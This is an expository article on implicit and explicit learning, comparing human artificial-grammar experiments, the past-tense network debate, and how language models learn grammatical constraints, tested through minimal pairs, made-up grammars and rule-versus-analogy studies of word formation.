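# Implicit and explicit learning in neural language models: effects on accuracy, reliability and control

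## What implicit and explicit learning mean, and how rule-based systems work

Implicit learning means learning a pattern from examples, without anyone stating the rule behind it. Explicit learning means starting from a stated rule, or reaching one by forming a guess in words or symbols and testing it. Both terms come from the psychology of human learning but also apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn grammar, facts and arithmetic mostly from examples of text.

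The English past tense illustrates the difference. A programmer can write a program that contains the rule "add -ed" and a list of exceptions, such as "went" for "go" and "sang" for "sing". The program returns "jumped" for "jump" because one line of its code adds the ending. Or the programmer can train a network of simple numerical units on pairs such as walk/walked and sing/sang, adjusting the numbers inside it after each mistake. The trained network may also return "jumped", even if that verb was not in its training data, but it contains no written rule for adding "-ed". The two systems produce similar outputs for common verbs but different outputs for unusual ones.

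### How a rule-based system runs

A rule is a symbolic statement of a pattern that applies to every case meeting its conditions. A rule-based system is a program whose behaviour follows from rules that people wrote. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The program compares the input with the conditions, selects a rule that matches and carries out its action. Larger systems then repeat the cycle on the result until nothing matches any more. A small past-tense program might try four rules in order:

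1. If the verb is on the exception list, output the listed form.
2. If the verb ends in *e*, add *d*.
3. If the verb ends in a consonant and *y*, replace the *y* with *ied*.
4. Otherwise, add *ed*.

"Go" stops at the exception list, "bake" at the rule for *e*, "carry" at the rule for *y*, and "jump" at the last rule. The order matters because if the last rule came first, every verb would match it and "go" would become "goed". Systems in which several rules can match at once need a policy for choosing among them, such as preferring the most specific.

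A rule-based system applies its rules exactly because a rule's condition either matches the input or doesn't. Whether a rule for verbs ending in *e* applies depends only on the last letter, not on the verb's meaning, frequency or similarity to other verbs. The system always turns an invented verb such as "rick" into "ricked", just as it turns "walk" into "walked".

The weakness has the same source, since the program can use only what its author wrote. These four rules turn "stop" into "stoped" because the author forgot that English doubles some final consonants. If the list contains "go" but not "undergo", the program outputs "undergoed". "Ring" is a harder problem because its past tense is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for surrounding a city with walls, and a program that looks only at the verb's spelling cannot tell the two apart. The program gives no warning when it makes these errors,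 but they are easy to trace, and the author can fix "stop" and "undergo" with a line or two each.

Much early work on language took this route. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace it to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who proposed in 1957 that a set of formal rules could generate the well-formed sentences of a language. Programmers built parsers on that idea. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's conversational program of 1971, needed a complex set of ad hoc rules to process what its users typed. Machine translation also began with rules. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system that translated Russian sentences into English using six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s encoded specialists' judgement as if-then rules. MYCIN, at Stanford, used several hundred of them to suggest antibiotics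 for serious infections, and doctors could ask to see the rules behind a suggestion.

A statistical approach developed alongside rule-based systems. In a 1949 memorandum, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed that computers could translate using statistical techniques. His proposal led to models that estimate how likely a sequence of words is by counting word combinations in a body of text. According to Millière and Buckner, these models at first lagged behind the rule-based ones and had only modest success in toy applications.

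### People who judge correctly without knowing why

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967 to describe something he saw in people. *Implicit Learning*, a history of the field by Paul Reber, Laura Batterink and colleagues, explains that his experiment was a laboratory stand-in for language learning. Participants study strings of letters such as MTTV and VXVRXVT. The strings come from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points and arrows in which each arrow carries a letter and each path from entrance to exit spells a legal string. In one widely used grammar, M can be followed by V but never by X, so MXVT is illegal. After the study phase, the experimenter tells participants for the first time that the strings followed rules, and asks them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They do better than chance, usually without being able to say what the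 rules are.

Reber concluded that people had abstracted the grammar unconsciously. Other psychologists have disputed both that people abstracted the grammar and that they were unaware of what they had learned.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, challenged the claim that people learn rules. Some of their students studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes. Others studied only a jumbled list of the letter pairs in those strings, so they could not work out a grammar. Everyone then judged the same new strings. Excluding strings with an illegal first letter, which the pair group could not detect, the whole-string group got 59% right and the pair group got 61%.

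In a further experiment, some illegal strings contained a pair of letters that the grammar never allows, while others contained a legal pair in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of illegal strings they rejected minus the percentage of legal strings they rejected, so that guessing gives zero. The score was about 20 for illegal pairs and 7 for misplaced ones. Seven is low but reliably above the control group's score, so the students had learned a little about position, but mostly which letters go together.

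In tasks without letter strings, too, learners can pick up the statistical patterns that rules produce without learning the rules themselves. Perruchet (2008), in his review *Implicit Learning*, describes a task in which people tracked a target that jumped among the four quarters of a screen. The jumps came in blocks of five, with two random positions followed by three that depended on rules. People became faster on the rule-governed jumps although they did not know the blocks existed, and the original experimenters inferred an unconscious mechanism for discovering rules. But the rules happened never to send the target back and forth between two positions, so these movements were rarer overall and occurred only on random trials. Anyone who came to expect them less would have been slower on those trials and faster on the others, without knowing the rules.

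The best evidence that people learn something more abstract comes from experiments that swap the letters between study and test, such as by replacing every M with a C and every X with a P. Participants still score above chance. Seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns like *gatiti* later listened longer to *wofewo* than to *wofefe*, although every test syllable was new to them. Memory for particular pairs cannot explain these results, but noticing that a string ends in a repetition is much less than knowing a grammar.

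It is harder to settle whether people are aware of what they have learned. Perruchet and Pacteau had another group rate, on a six-point scale, how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 possible letter pairs. Pairs from the study strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. A simulated participant who rejected any string containing an unrecognised pair scored 19 on the grammar test, against 17 for the real students. Conscious recognition of letter pairs was therefore enough to account for people's judgements, even if they could not have volunteered that knowledge when asked for the rules.

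In *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, a 2024 replication with an artificial language, participants chose between determiners (words like "the"), and the correct choice depended on whether the noun was animate. Those who reported no awareness of this rule still scored above chance, but they could have been relying on a conscious feeling of familiarity or on analogy with phrases they had studied. Better tests of awareness may not help much. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* argues that if a gut feeling can raise someone's score on such a test, the score is weak evidence about whether the learning was conscious. People in these experiments probably know only part of the grammar and can recognise more of what they know than they can put into words.

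### Three questions inside one word

Researchers use "implicit" to mean several things, and VanPatten and Smith collect the definitions in *Explicit and Implicit Learning in Second Language Acquisition*. Reber's 1993 definition requires that people neither consciously try to learn nor have explicit knowledge afterwards, while others depend only on intention. The meaning of "explicit" varies as much. In 1976, Reber advised an explicit group to look for the rules but never told them what the rules were. Some later researchers studying second languages called a condition explicit because participants received an explanation of the rule.

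Looking for a rule is different from being given one, and neither guarantees that a person can state the rule afterwards. In *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning*, Moreton and Pertsova (2024) taught 671 people invented words with hidden patterns across five online experiments. Every condition produced both implicit and explicit learners, including the conditions meant to favour only one kind. Some participants spontaneously found and named the phonetic feature that mattered. Earlier research on non-linguistic patterns suggests that the two kinds can be told apart because explicit learners tend to improve abruptly and can then state the rule, while implicit learners improve gradually and cannot.

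Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether someone stated the pattern to the holder or the holder induced it from examples. The second is where the pattern is stored, which for a computer system may be in numerical weights, the text of a prompt, or program code. The third is whether the holder can state the pattern.

| Holder | Acquisition | Location | Can the holder state it? |
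|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense program | A programmer wrote it | Program code | Anyone can read it in the code |
| Pupil taught "add -ed" | Told | Memory | Yes |
| Participant in Reber's experiment | Induced from strings | Memory | Hardly, though many recognise the letter pairs |
| Past-tense network | Induced from verb pairs | Weights | No, it outputs only verb forms |

The answers can also change independently. For example, a native speaker who reads a grammar book at thirty may learn to state a rule she has followed since she was four. Whether learning was implicit or explicit answers the question of acquisition, but doesn't determine the answers to the other two questions.

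### The past-tense debate

The verb network in the table is real, and the argument over it first made these questions pressing for neural networks. Young English speakers tend to get a few common verbs right at first, such as "came" and "went", then start saying "comed" and "goed", and later return to the correct forms. They also produce "ricked" when an experimenter teaches them the made-up verb "rick". Many linguists took this as proof that children acquire a rule, even if they cannot state it.

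*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) offered an alternative to explicit rules, illustrated with a borrowed comparison to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular cells, but the cells form because balls of wax press against one another, and the rule isn't stated anywhere in the wax.

Their network had 460 input units, which represented the sounds of a verb, and 460 output units, which represented the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of phonetic features from three neighbouring sounds. A weighted connection ran from every input unit to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all zero at the start. For each output unit *i* the network adds up the weights from the active inputs,

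net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼ* *wᵢⱼ*

and switches the unit on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net*ᵢ* − *θᵢ*)/*T*))

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight from input unit *j* to output unit *i*, *θᵢ* is the output unit's threshold, and *T* sets how random the response is. Training compares the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If an output unit is off but should be on, the procedure raises the weights from all active inputs by a small fixed amount and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If a unit is on but should be off, it does the reverse. If a unit is correct, its weights and threshold don't change.

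Rumelhart and McClelland then tried the network on 86 verbs that it had not seen in training. The correct form was among its answers for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and it always used the right version of the ending (a *t* sound in "carped", a *d* sound in "browned"). It produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling". During training it had also over-regularised irregular verbs for a time, much as children do. They argued that rule-like behaviour, including on new words, does not require a stored rule. Children do not follow the rule perfectly either. In the classic study with invented verbs, young children gave the regular past tense only 51% of the time.

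The same results also provide the best evidence for the rule account. The network gave no clear answer for "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" or "glare", and for "mail" it proposed "membled" as well as "mailed". A program with an "-ed" rule would always produce "jumped" from "jump". McClelland and Patterson, who argue for the network account, summarise the rule account as holding that the rule applies to any verb stem, regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency. A network of this kind generalises to new verbs through the features they share with verbs it has learned, so it handles them less well when they share fewer features.

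Pinker and Prince added in their 1988 reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, that the network could not represent certain words or learn many rules that languages have, yet could learn rules found in no human language. The last objection seems the most damaging to the network as a theory of how children learn language, because a mechanism that learns such rules just as readily does little to explain why human languages look the way they do.

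McClelland and Patterson answer that, if the rule account were right, children would acquire the past tense suddenly, and a verb's sound and meaning would not affect how people inflect it. They argue that children acquire it gradually and that both sound and meaning have an effect.

Pinker and Prince's question was which theory of the psychology of language is true, and they held that only a study of what people learn, and how they learn it, could answer it. People often remember the dispute as being about whether networks can learn rules at all, but in a later letter Pinker and Prince denied ever having claimed that such networks could not learn the past-tense rule in principle. In the 1988 paper they had allowed that networks might implement rules, replace them, or work with some new kind of symbol. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, though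 they thought the network's core ideas had shifted attention in the study of language towards statistical structure.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network like the past-tense network, but it is far larger and is trained on many kinds of text instead of pairs of verbs. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has up to 70 billion weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers.

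The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and the pieces need not be meaningful. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The cat is on the", "mat" should get a high probability and "of" a very low one. A separate step picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the sequence. The model then repeats the computation on the longer sequence, and can produce whole essays this way. The usual architecture, the Transformer, uses a mechanism called self-attention to weigh the earlier parts of the text at each step, so that the model can connect "it" with a noun several sentences back.

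Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a collection of books, websites, articles and code, which for Llama 2 came to about two trillion tokens. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This method is distantly descended from Rumelhart and McClelland's adjustments. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples or rewards to change how the model behaves. For example, it can make the model answer questions instead of continuing them, or refuse certain requests. Both stages are in-weight learning.

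The prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it, including any instructions and examples. A user can state a rule in the prompt ("give every date as day, month, year") or show a few cases and let the model continue the pattern. Learning a task this way is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. Researchers have compared the two kinds of learning with artificial grammars much like Reber's. Programmers can also put a rule in ordinary code around the model, which checks or restricts the model's output as exactly as the four-line verb program applies its rule. The same date rule could be in the weights after fine-tuning, in the prompt, or in the surrounding code. Deleting the prompt removes the instruction in it but not what the model learned in training.

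## How predicting the next word teaches constraints nobody wrote down

In standard English, the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" can continue with "are" but not "is", because the verb agrees with the subject, "keys", regardless of any noun in between. Nobody gives a language model this rule, but its pretraining text may well contain these words, and the model then has to predict the next one.

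### One training step

The model first gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a score, *zᵢ*, which can be any number. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(*zⱼ*)

Suppose this gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "are" 0.3, and all other tokens 0.1 between them. The document continues with "are". The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the word that came next:

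loss = −log *p*(are) = −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20

A model that gave "are" a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 4.6.

The next step is to find how the loss changes when each score rises slightly. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the loss as −*z*(are) + log Σ*ⱼ* e^(*zⱼ*). Its slope with respect to each word's score is that word's probability, minus one if the word is correct.

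| Word | Probability | Slope of the loss | Change to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.3 | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 | up, in proportion to 0.7 |
| is | 0.6 | 0.6 | down, in proportion to 0.6 |
| all others together | 0.1 | 0.1 | down, in proportion to 0.1 |

If training could move the scores directly, with a step half the size of the slope, the score for "are" would rise by 0.35 and the score for "is" would fall by 0.30. Their probabilities would then be about 0.44 and 0.46, and the loss would fall from 1.20 to about 0.82.

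Training can only change weights, though, so it works out how much each weight *w* contributed to each score:

∂loss/∂*w* = Σ*ᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*) ∂*zᵢ*/∂*w*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. Each update changes the weights slightly, making "are" more likely in this sentence and "is" less likely. Unlike Rumelhart and McClelland's procedure, this one never quite stops adjusting the weights, because a model that already gives "are" a probability of 0.9 still gets a push of 0.1.

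### Why the subject matters, and when a shortcut will do

A single training step on this sentence teaches the model very little. It may strengthen a useful connection from "keys" to "are", but it may just as well strengthen a useless one from "cabinet" to "are". Training on "The cabinet is empty" undoes the useless change, while "The keys are here" and "The keys on the table are mine" reinforce the useful one. Over millions of sentences, conflicting changes mostly cancel and consistent ones add up. For verbs, the consistent changes are those that link the subject's number to the verb's form.

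How strongly training favours matching a verb to its subject depends on the corpus. The subject is often also the nearest noun before the verb, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will predict nearly as well. Suppose the nearest noun has the same grammatical number as the subject in 95 cases out of 100. A model that used only the nearest noun could do no better than give the matching verb form a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of −(0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05), or about 0.20. A model that tracked the subject perfectly could get close to 0. That difference of about 0.20 is the only incentive training gives the model to learn the real constraint. If the nearest noun matched the subject in all 100 cases, the shortcut and the constraint would have the same loss, and the objective would favour neither.

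Models do use such shortcuts for part of training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked models of 14 to 410 million weights through training, with ten runs of each size. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" in nearly every sentence, since "is" is the more common word. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, they started matching the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy jumped for plural subjects followed directly by the verb, stayed low for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and fell for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. It improved on every kind of sentence only after that. Average accuracy over all sentences rose gradually, which hid these stages. People also make more agreement errors when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb.

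*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the sentence about the keys, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the right verb the higher probability both times. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the median for ten models with 410 million weights each was 96.9%. By the end of training, the median was 91.7%, and the remaining errors involved an intervening noun of the opposite number, so the models had not entirely stopped using the shortcut.

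The researchers also looked for the parts of a larger model, with about a billion weights, that made verbs agree with their subjects at the end of training. Ten units that respond to plural subjects pass the information to one attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and eight further units then adjust the scores of the verb forms. When the researchers replaced the activity of these parts with its average, the model's margin in favour of the right verb shrank by 78%. The same parts also handled sentences from Wikipedia but failed on template sentences with an added adverb, so the model had learned much more than a list of remembered phrases, but not a fully general rule.

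A pilot experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in a tiny model. The model was trained on template sentences in which each noun between the subject and the verb was randomly singular or plural, so matching the verb to the nearest noun was not a reliable shortcut. Its accuracy was 99.2–99.4% whether there were no intervening nouns or three. In three of four runs, cutting a single connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The sentences were far simpler than English, but the architecture and training objective were standard, so the imperfect agreement of ordinary models is probably due in large part to their training data.

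### Testing with minimal pairs

These experiments all use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, with one sentence acceptable and the other not. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence and counts how often the acceptable one is more probable. Guessing gives 50%. BLiMP, one of the most widely used collections, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each.

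It seems simpler to ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. But Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could have learned all the same structure and still be unable to answer. They also explain why the tester needs a pair and can't just look for sentences with low probability. The probability of a string *s* depends on how likely anyone is to want to express a given message *m*, as well as on whether the wording is grammatical (*g* = 1) or contains an error (*g* = 0):

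P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*), summed over all messages *m* and both values of *g*

GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. The sentences in a good minimal pair mean nearly the same thing, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

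Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B both scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. The researchers then pooled all the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This figure never rose above 75%, even after they corrected the scores for length and word frequency.

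Critics such as the linguist Evelina Leivada take this overlap as a sign that models lack people's grasp of grammar, since a person can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good version of it. Hu and colleagues answer that the overlap is to be expected when the messages vary, however much grammar the model has learned. That seems a sound defence of the test, but it also means that a sentence's probability is not a judgement of grammaticality, and that testers have to isolate the effect of grammar by careful comparison.

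A high score also does not show how the model got it. As Michaelov and Arnett note, a program that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences scores well above chance on several BLiMP sets, although it has no representation of a grammatical subject. Even for a neural network, a minimal pair cannot show whether the model learned a rule or an analogy with familiar sentences. A model can also pass with common words and fail with rarer ones. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) reports that models did worst on the ergative, by far the rarest of the three noun forms in its 370 tests.

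### Made-up grammars

A model can score well on English text in many ways. To find out which constraints are easier to learn, researchers can change the language and hold everything else fixed. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) did this with case marking in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*. Some languages mark a subject or an object only if it has a certain property. Hebrew, for instance, puts the word *et* before the object "the student", but not before the object "a student".

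The researchers made 18 versions of a corpus of about 184 million tokens of English subtitles, each using a different rule to insert an artificial marker into simple subject-verb-object clauses. They trained a new copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each version. Under one rule, the marker P follows any animate object, so "The doctor helped the boy" becomes "The doctor helped the boy P", while "I read the book" stays as it is. They tested each model on 1,000 new minimal pairs. The rule required the marker in half of them and forbade it in the rest, so a model that always used it would get 50%.

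The models learned local rules, which depended on one noun phrase, more easily than global rules, which compared the subject with the object. Average accuracy was 0.77 for local rules and 0.59 for global ones, which is not far above chance. The models nearly always put the marker in the right position but had trouble deciding whether a sentence needed one.

The direction of a rule also affected how well the models learned it. Languages tend to mark the unusual case, such as an animate object, since objects are more often inanimate. Among the local rules, the models scored 0.85 on rules with this natural direction and 0.68 on the inverse rules, which mark the usual case. Pinker and Prince had objected that the past-tense network would learn rules found in no human language. These models also learned such rules, but less well than human ones, even though nobody had built in a preference.

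The models resemble human languages only in part. Human languages mark objects this way much more often than subjects, while the models did only slightly better on object rules (0.79) than on subject rules (0.74). Marker frequency also complicates the main result. A rule that marks unusual cases puts the marker in fewer sentences, and across the 18 rules the models did better when fewer sentences carried it. This relationship nearly disappeared among the best-learned rules, but there were only six of them. Deng and colleagues also ran each rule only once, and on a base of English, which itself marks the less common plural and leaves the singular bare. The advantage of local rules fits the training objective well, since a nearby cue reduces the loss on the next word more directly than a comparison across the clause.

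### The order in which skills appear

If easy and frequent patterns reduce the loss first, different models should learn things in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights and different training data. They wrote 91 small tasks. Some are single operations, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chain operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

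The models learned the tasks in much the same order. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and last the harder combinations. The agreement held only when success meant reaching a fixed threshold, and it dropped substantially when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score.

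They also expected models to learn a combined task no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models build complex skills from simpler ones. A model may sometimes learn the combined task as a separate pattern.

Models also learn grammatical form well before meaning, at least for some rare constructions. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) examines "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who reads "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" can infer that the tiny rock is easier to lift. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to follow-up sentences saying "easier" and "harder". World knowledge favours "easier"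 anyway, so they made the same comparison after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", and counted an item as correct only if "let alone" shifted the probabilities further towards the right answer than "or" did.

They tested 36 models. Even very small ones did well on form. For example, they gave a low probability to "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which lacks the negation that the "let alone" construction needs. On meaning, models below roughly 400 million weights were generally at or below chance, and so was every model trained on about as much text as a person encounters. In a 12-billion-weight model, accuracy on form peaked early in training, while accuracy on meaning climbed much later, alongside knowledge of physical relations. That model also followed the construction when it contradicted common sense, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one",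 so it was not just repeating what is usually true of rocks.

### What this says about innate grammar

Linguists have argued for decades over whether children could learn grammar from what they hear alone. The case for innate grammar starts from the difficulty in the worked example, where two patterns that fit the data equally well have the same loss. Chomsky's version of the argument is called the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out its steps and standard examples in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. The best-known example concerns questions.

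To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A child who has heard only short questions such as "Will the man leave?" could instead conclude that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves, which would give "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Only sentences with two auxiliaries in the right arrangement show which rule is correct, and by one count they make up less than 0.1% of adults' speech to children. Parents don't explain the difference, yet children between about three and five get it right. Chomskyans conclude that children must be born with a constraint specific to language, that grammatical rules depend on the structure of a sentence and not on the order of its words.

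When two rules fit everything a learner has heard, more computing power does not help the learner choose between them, so it needs some bias. The disagreement is over whether that bias has to be specific to language.

On the usage-based view, children get indirect evidence about how questions are formed from sentences that are not questions. A phrase like "the man who did read the book" behaves as a unit in many kinds of sentence, and a learner that predicts all of them with the same general abilities may find a pattern based on structure simpler than one based on word order. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) makes a more radical case, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. On his view, frequency of use organises language, and a rule is just a high-frequency pattern, with exceptions at the other end of the same scale. Mańczak also held that an analysis is proved by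 synthesis, as chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from those two alone. Borchmann argues that language models produce fluent language from the statistics of text, while no one has ever written a complete generative grammar of an actual language.

Large models undermine the claim that no general learner could pick up grammar from text, but they are much weaker evidence about children. According to *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026), the relevant evidence would be a learner with no language-specific bias that still comes to favour the constraints human languages have. To bear on the poverty of the stimulus, the learner would also have to do this with about as many words as a child hears. Yang and colleagues estimate that children hear roughly 10 to 50 million words between the ages of three and five, tens of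 thousands of times less than the text used to train Llama 2.

Since 2023 researchers have trained many models on such small corpora, notably in the BabyLM competition. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best model scored 0.81 on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million, against roughly 0.9 for individual people. Much of the learning thus happens early, and further improvement is slow. Scores are lower on the constructions central to the innateness argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on Yang and colleagues' benchmark. It was barely above chance on questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

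Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor establish the argument for innate grammar. They also doubt that the models resemble children closely enough to settle much. Most of the models go through their corpus several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Replacing transcribed speech with Wikipedia often made little difference to the scores, which would be surprising if the models learned as children do. The corpora also contain only text, while a child hears people talk about things that they and the child can both see.

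Yang and colleagues interpret their results more hopefully. Their models scored above chance overall after training on 10 million words, so innate syntax cannot be the only route to these generalisations, although children learn them from less input. To test the nativist idea that building in some knowledge of grammar should close the gap, they gave models three kinds of bias, two of them specific to language. These improved grammar scores in general but did not consistently help on the disputed constructions. Defenders of innate grammar can reply that these were the wrong biases, and their opponents that a text-only learner also lacks other things, such as a shared world to talk about. Either reply could be tested by adding what is supposedly missing, but so far nobody has produced a model that matches a five-year-old when trained on the input a five-year-old has had.

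## Rules or analogy: how models extend a pattern to new words

English has two common endings for turning an adjective into a noun, *-ity* as in "sensitivity" and *-ness* as in "selfishness". English speakers asked to make a noun from the invented adjective "friquish" choose "friquishness". GPT-J, a 2021 language model with about six billion weights, also gives "friquishness" a higher probability than "friquishity". Since the adjective is invented, neither the speakers nor the model can have memorised its noun form.

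On the rule account, the learner has acquired a rule like "after *-ish*, add *-ness*". Such a rule applies in the same way to every word in its category, familiar or new, as *Phonological reduplication in sign language* explains for the English plural.

On the exemplar account, the learner keeps specific words in memory, called exemplars, and extends the pattern by analogy rather than by a stated rule. For example, the learner adds *-ness* to "friquish" because it looks like "selfish" and "foolish", which take *-ness*. The best-known version is the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model. *Is Generalization General* describes it as assuming that people store examples of each category and compute how similar a new case is to them.

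### Why regular words cannot decide

The Pile, the public collection of text that GPT-J learned from, contains 1,502 different nouns in *-ishness* and none in *-ishity*. The rule and any comparison with stored words therefore both give "friquishness". Subject-verb agreement is also highly regular, so minimal pairs that test it cannot distinguish the two accounts either.

*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jian and Manning followed a small GPT-2 through training. The model's predictions separated verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before they separated the verbs within each class. Jian and Manning took this order as a sign that the model learns abstractions first, since a simple program that counted word combinations showed the opposite order.

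Houghton and Kapatsinski replied by building learners that cannot form abstractions at all. Each verb has its own record, and nothing passes between records. In the simplest version, the learner's estimate of which words follow a verb slides from complete ignorance to the truth:

estimate = (1 − *α*) × uniform + *α* × true distribution

Here *α* rises from 0 to 1 during learning, and "uniform" means every word is equally likely. This pure memoriser seemed to learn the classes first in 85% of simulated runs.

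A learner passes the test for classes when a verb is closer to its own class than to the other, however small the distances are. It passes the test for individual verbs only once the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed threshold. All the distances are tiny early in learning, so the learner usually passes the class test first. A second memoriser, which learned from individual observations, passed the tests in either order, depending on how much each observation changed its estimates. Jian and Manning's result is therefore compatible with both accounts.

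### Fitting both accounts to GPT-J's training text

Testing whether a model uses rules or analogy requires a pattern that varies. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler et al., 2025) uses *-ity* and *-ness* because the choice between them is nearly fixed after some adjective endings and open after others. Adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness* and those in *-able* mostly take *-ity*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either. The researchers fitted a rule learner and an exemplar model to the adjective-noun pairs in the Pile and compared how well each predicted GPT-J's choices on new words.

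The rule learner, by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, starts from pairs of words. *Developing biases* illustrates it with German plurals. From *Werk* and *Werke*, the learner derives the rule that the plural adds a final vowel, and as it processes more pairs, it merges such rules into more general ones. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words it gets right, lowered if few words match. For a new word, the learner applies the most reliable rule that fits.

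The exemplar model skips the rules and adds up similarities. In its usual form, the support for *-ness* on a new adjective *x* is

support(*x*, *-ness*) = Σ*ⱼ* *nⱼ* e^(−*d*(*x*, *j*)/*s*)

where *j* runs over all the stored adjectives that have a noun in *-ness*, *d* is the distance in sound between *x* and *j*, and *s* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The model computes the same sum for *-ity* and picks the ending with more support. Because similarity falls off exponentially, a few close neighbours can outweigh many distant ones. A single stored word with a similarity of 0.5 counts for more than twenty with a similarity of 0.02.

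Linguists distinguish word types, the different words in a text, from word tokens, the individual occurrences. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to the pieces of words that a language model reads.) The model generalises over types if the weight *nⱼ* is 1 for every word, and over tokens if *nⱼ* is the number of times the noun occurs in the Pile. The rule learner also comes in both versions.

The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives with each of the four endings, such as "tegornable" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They computed the probability GPT-J gave to each of the two nouns after 12 prompts, such as an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun.

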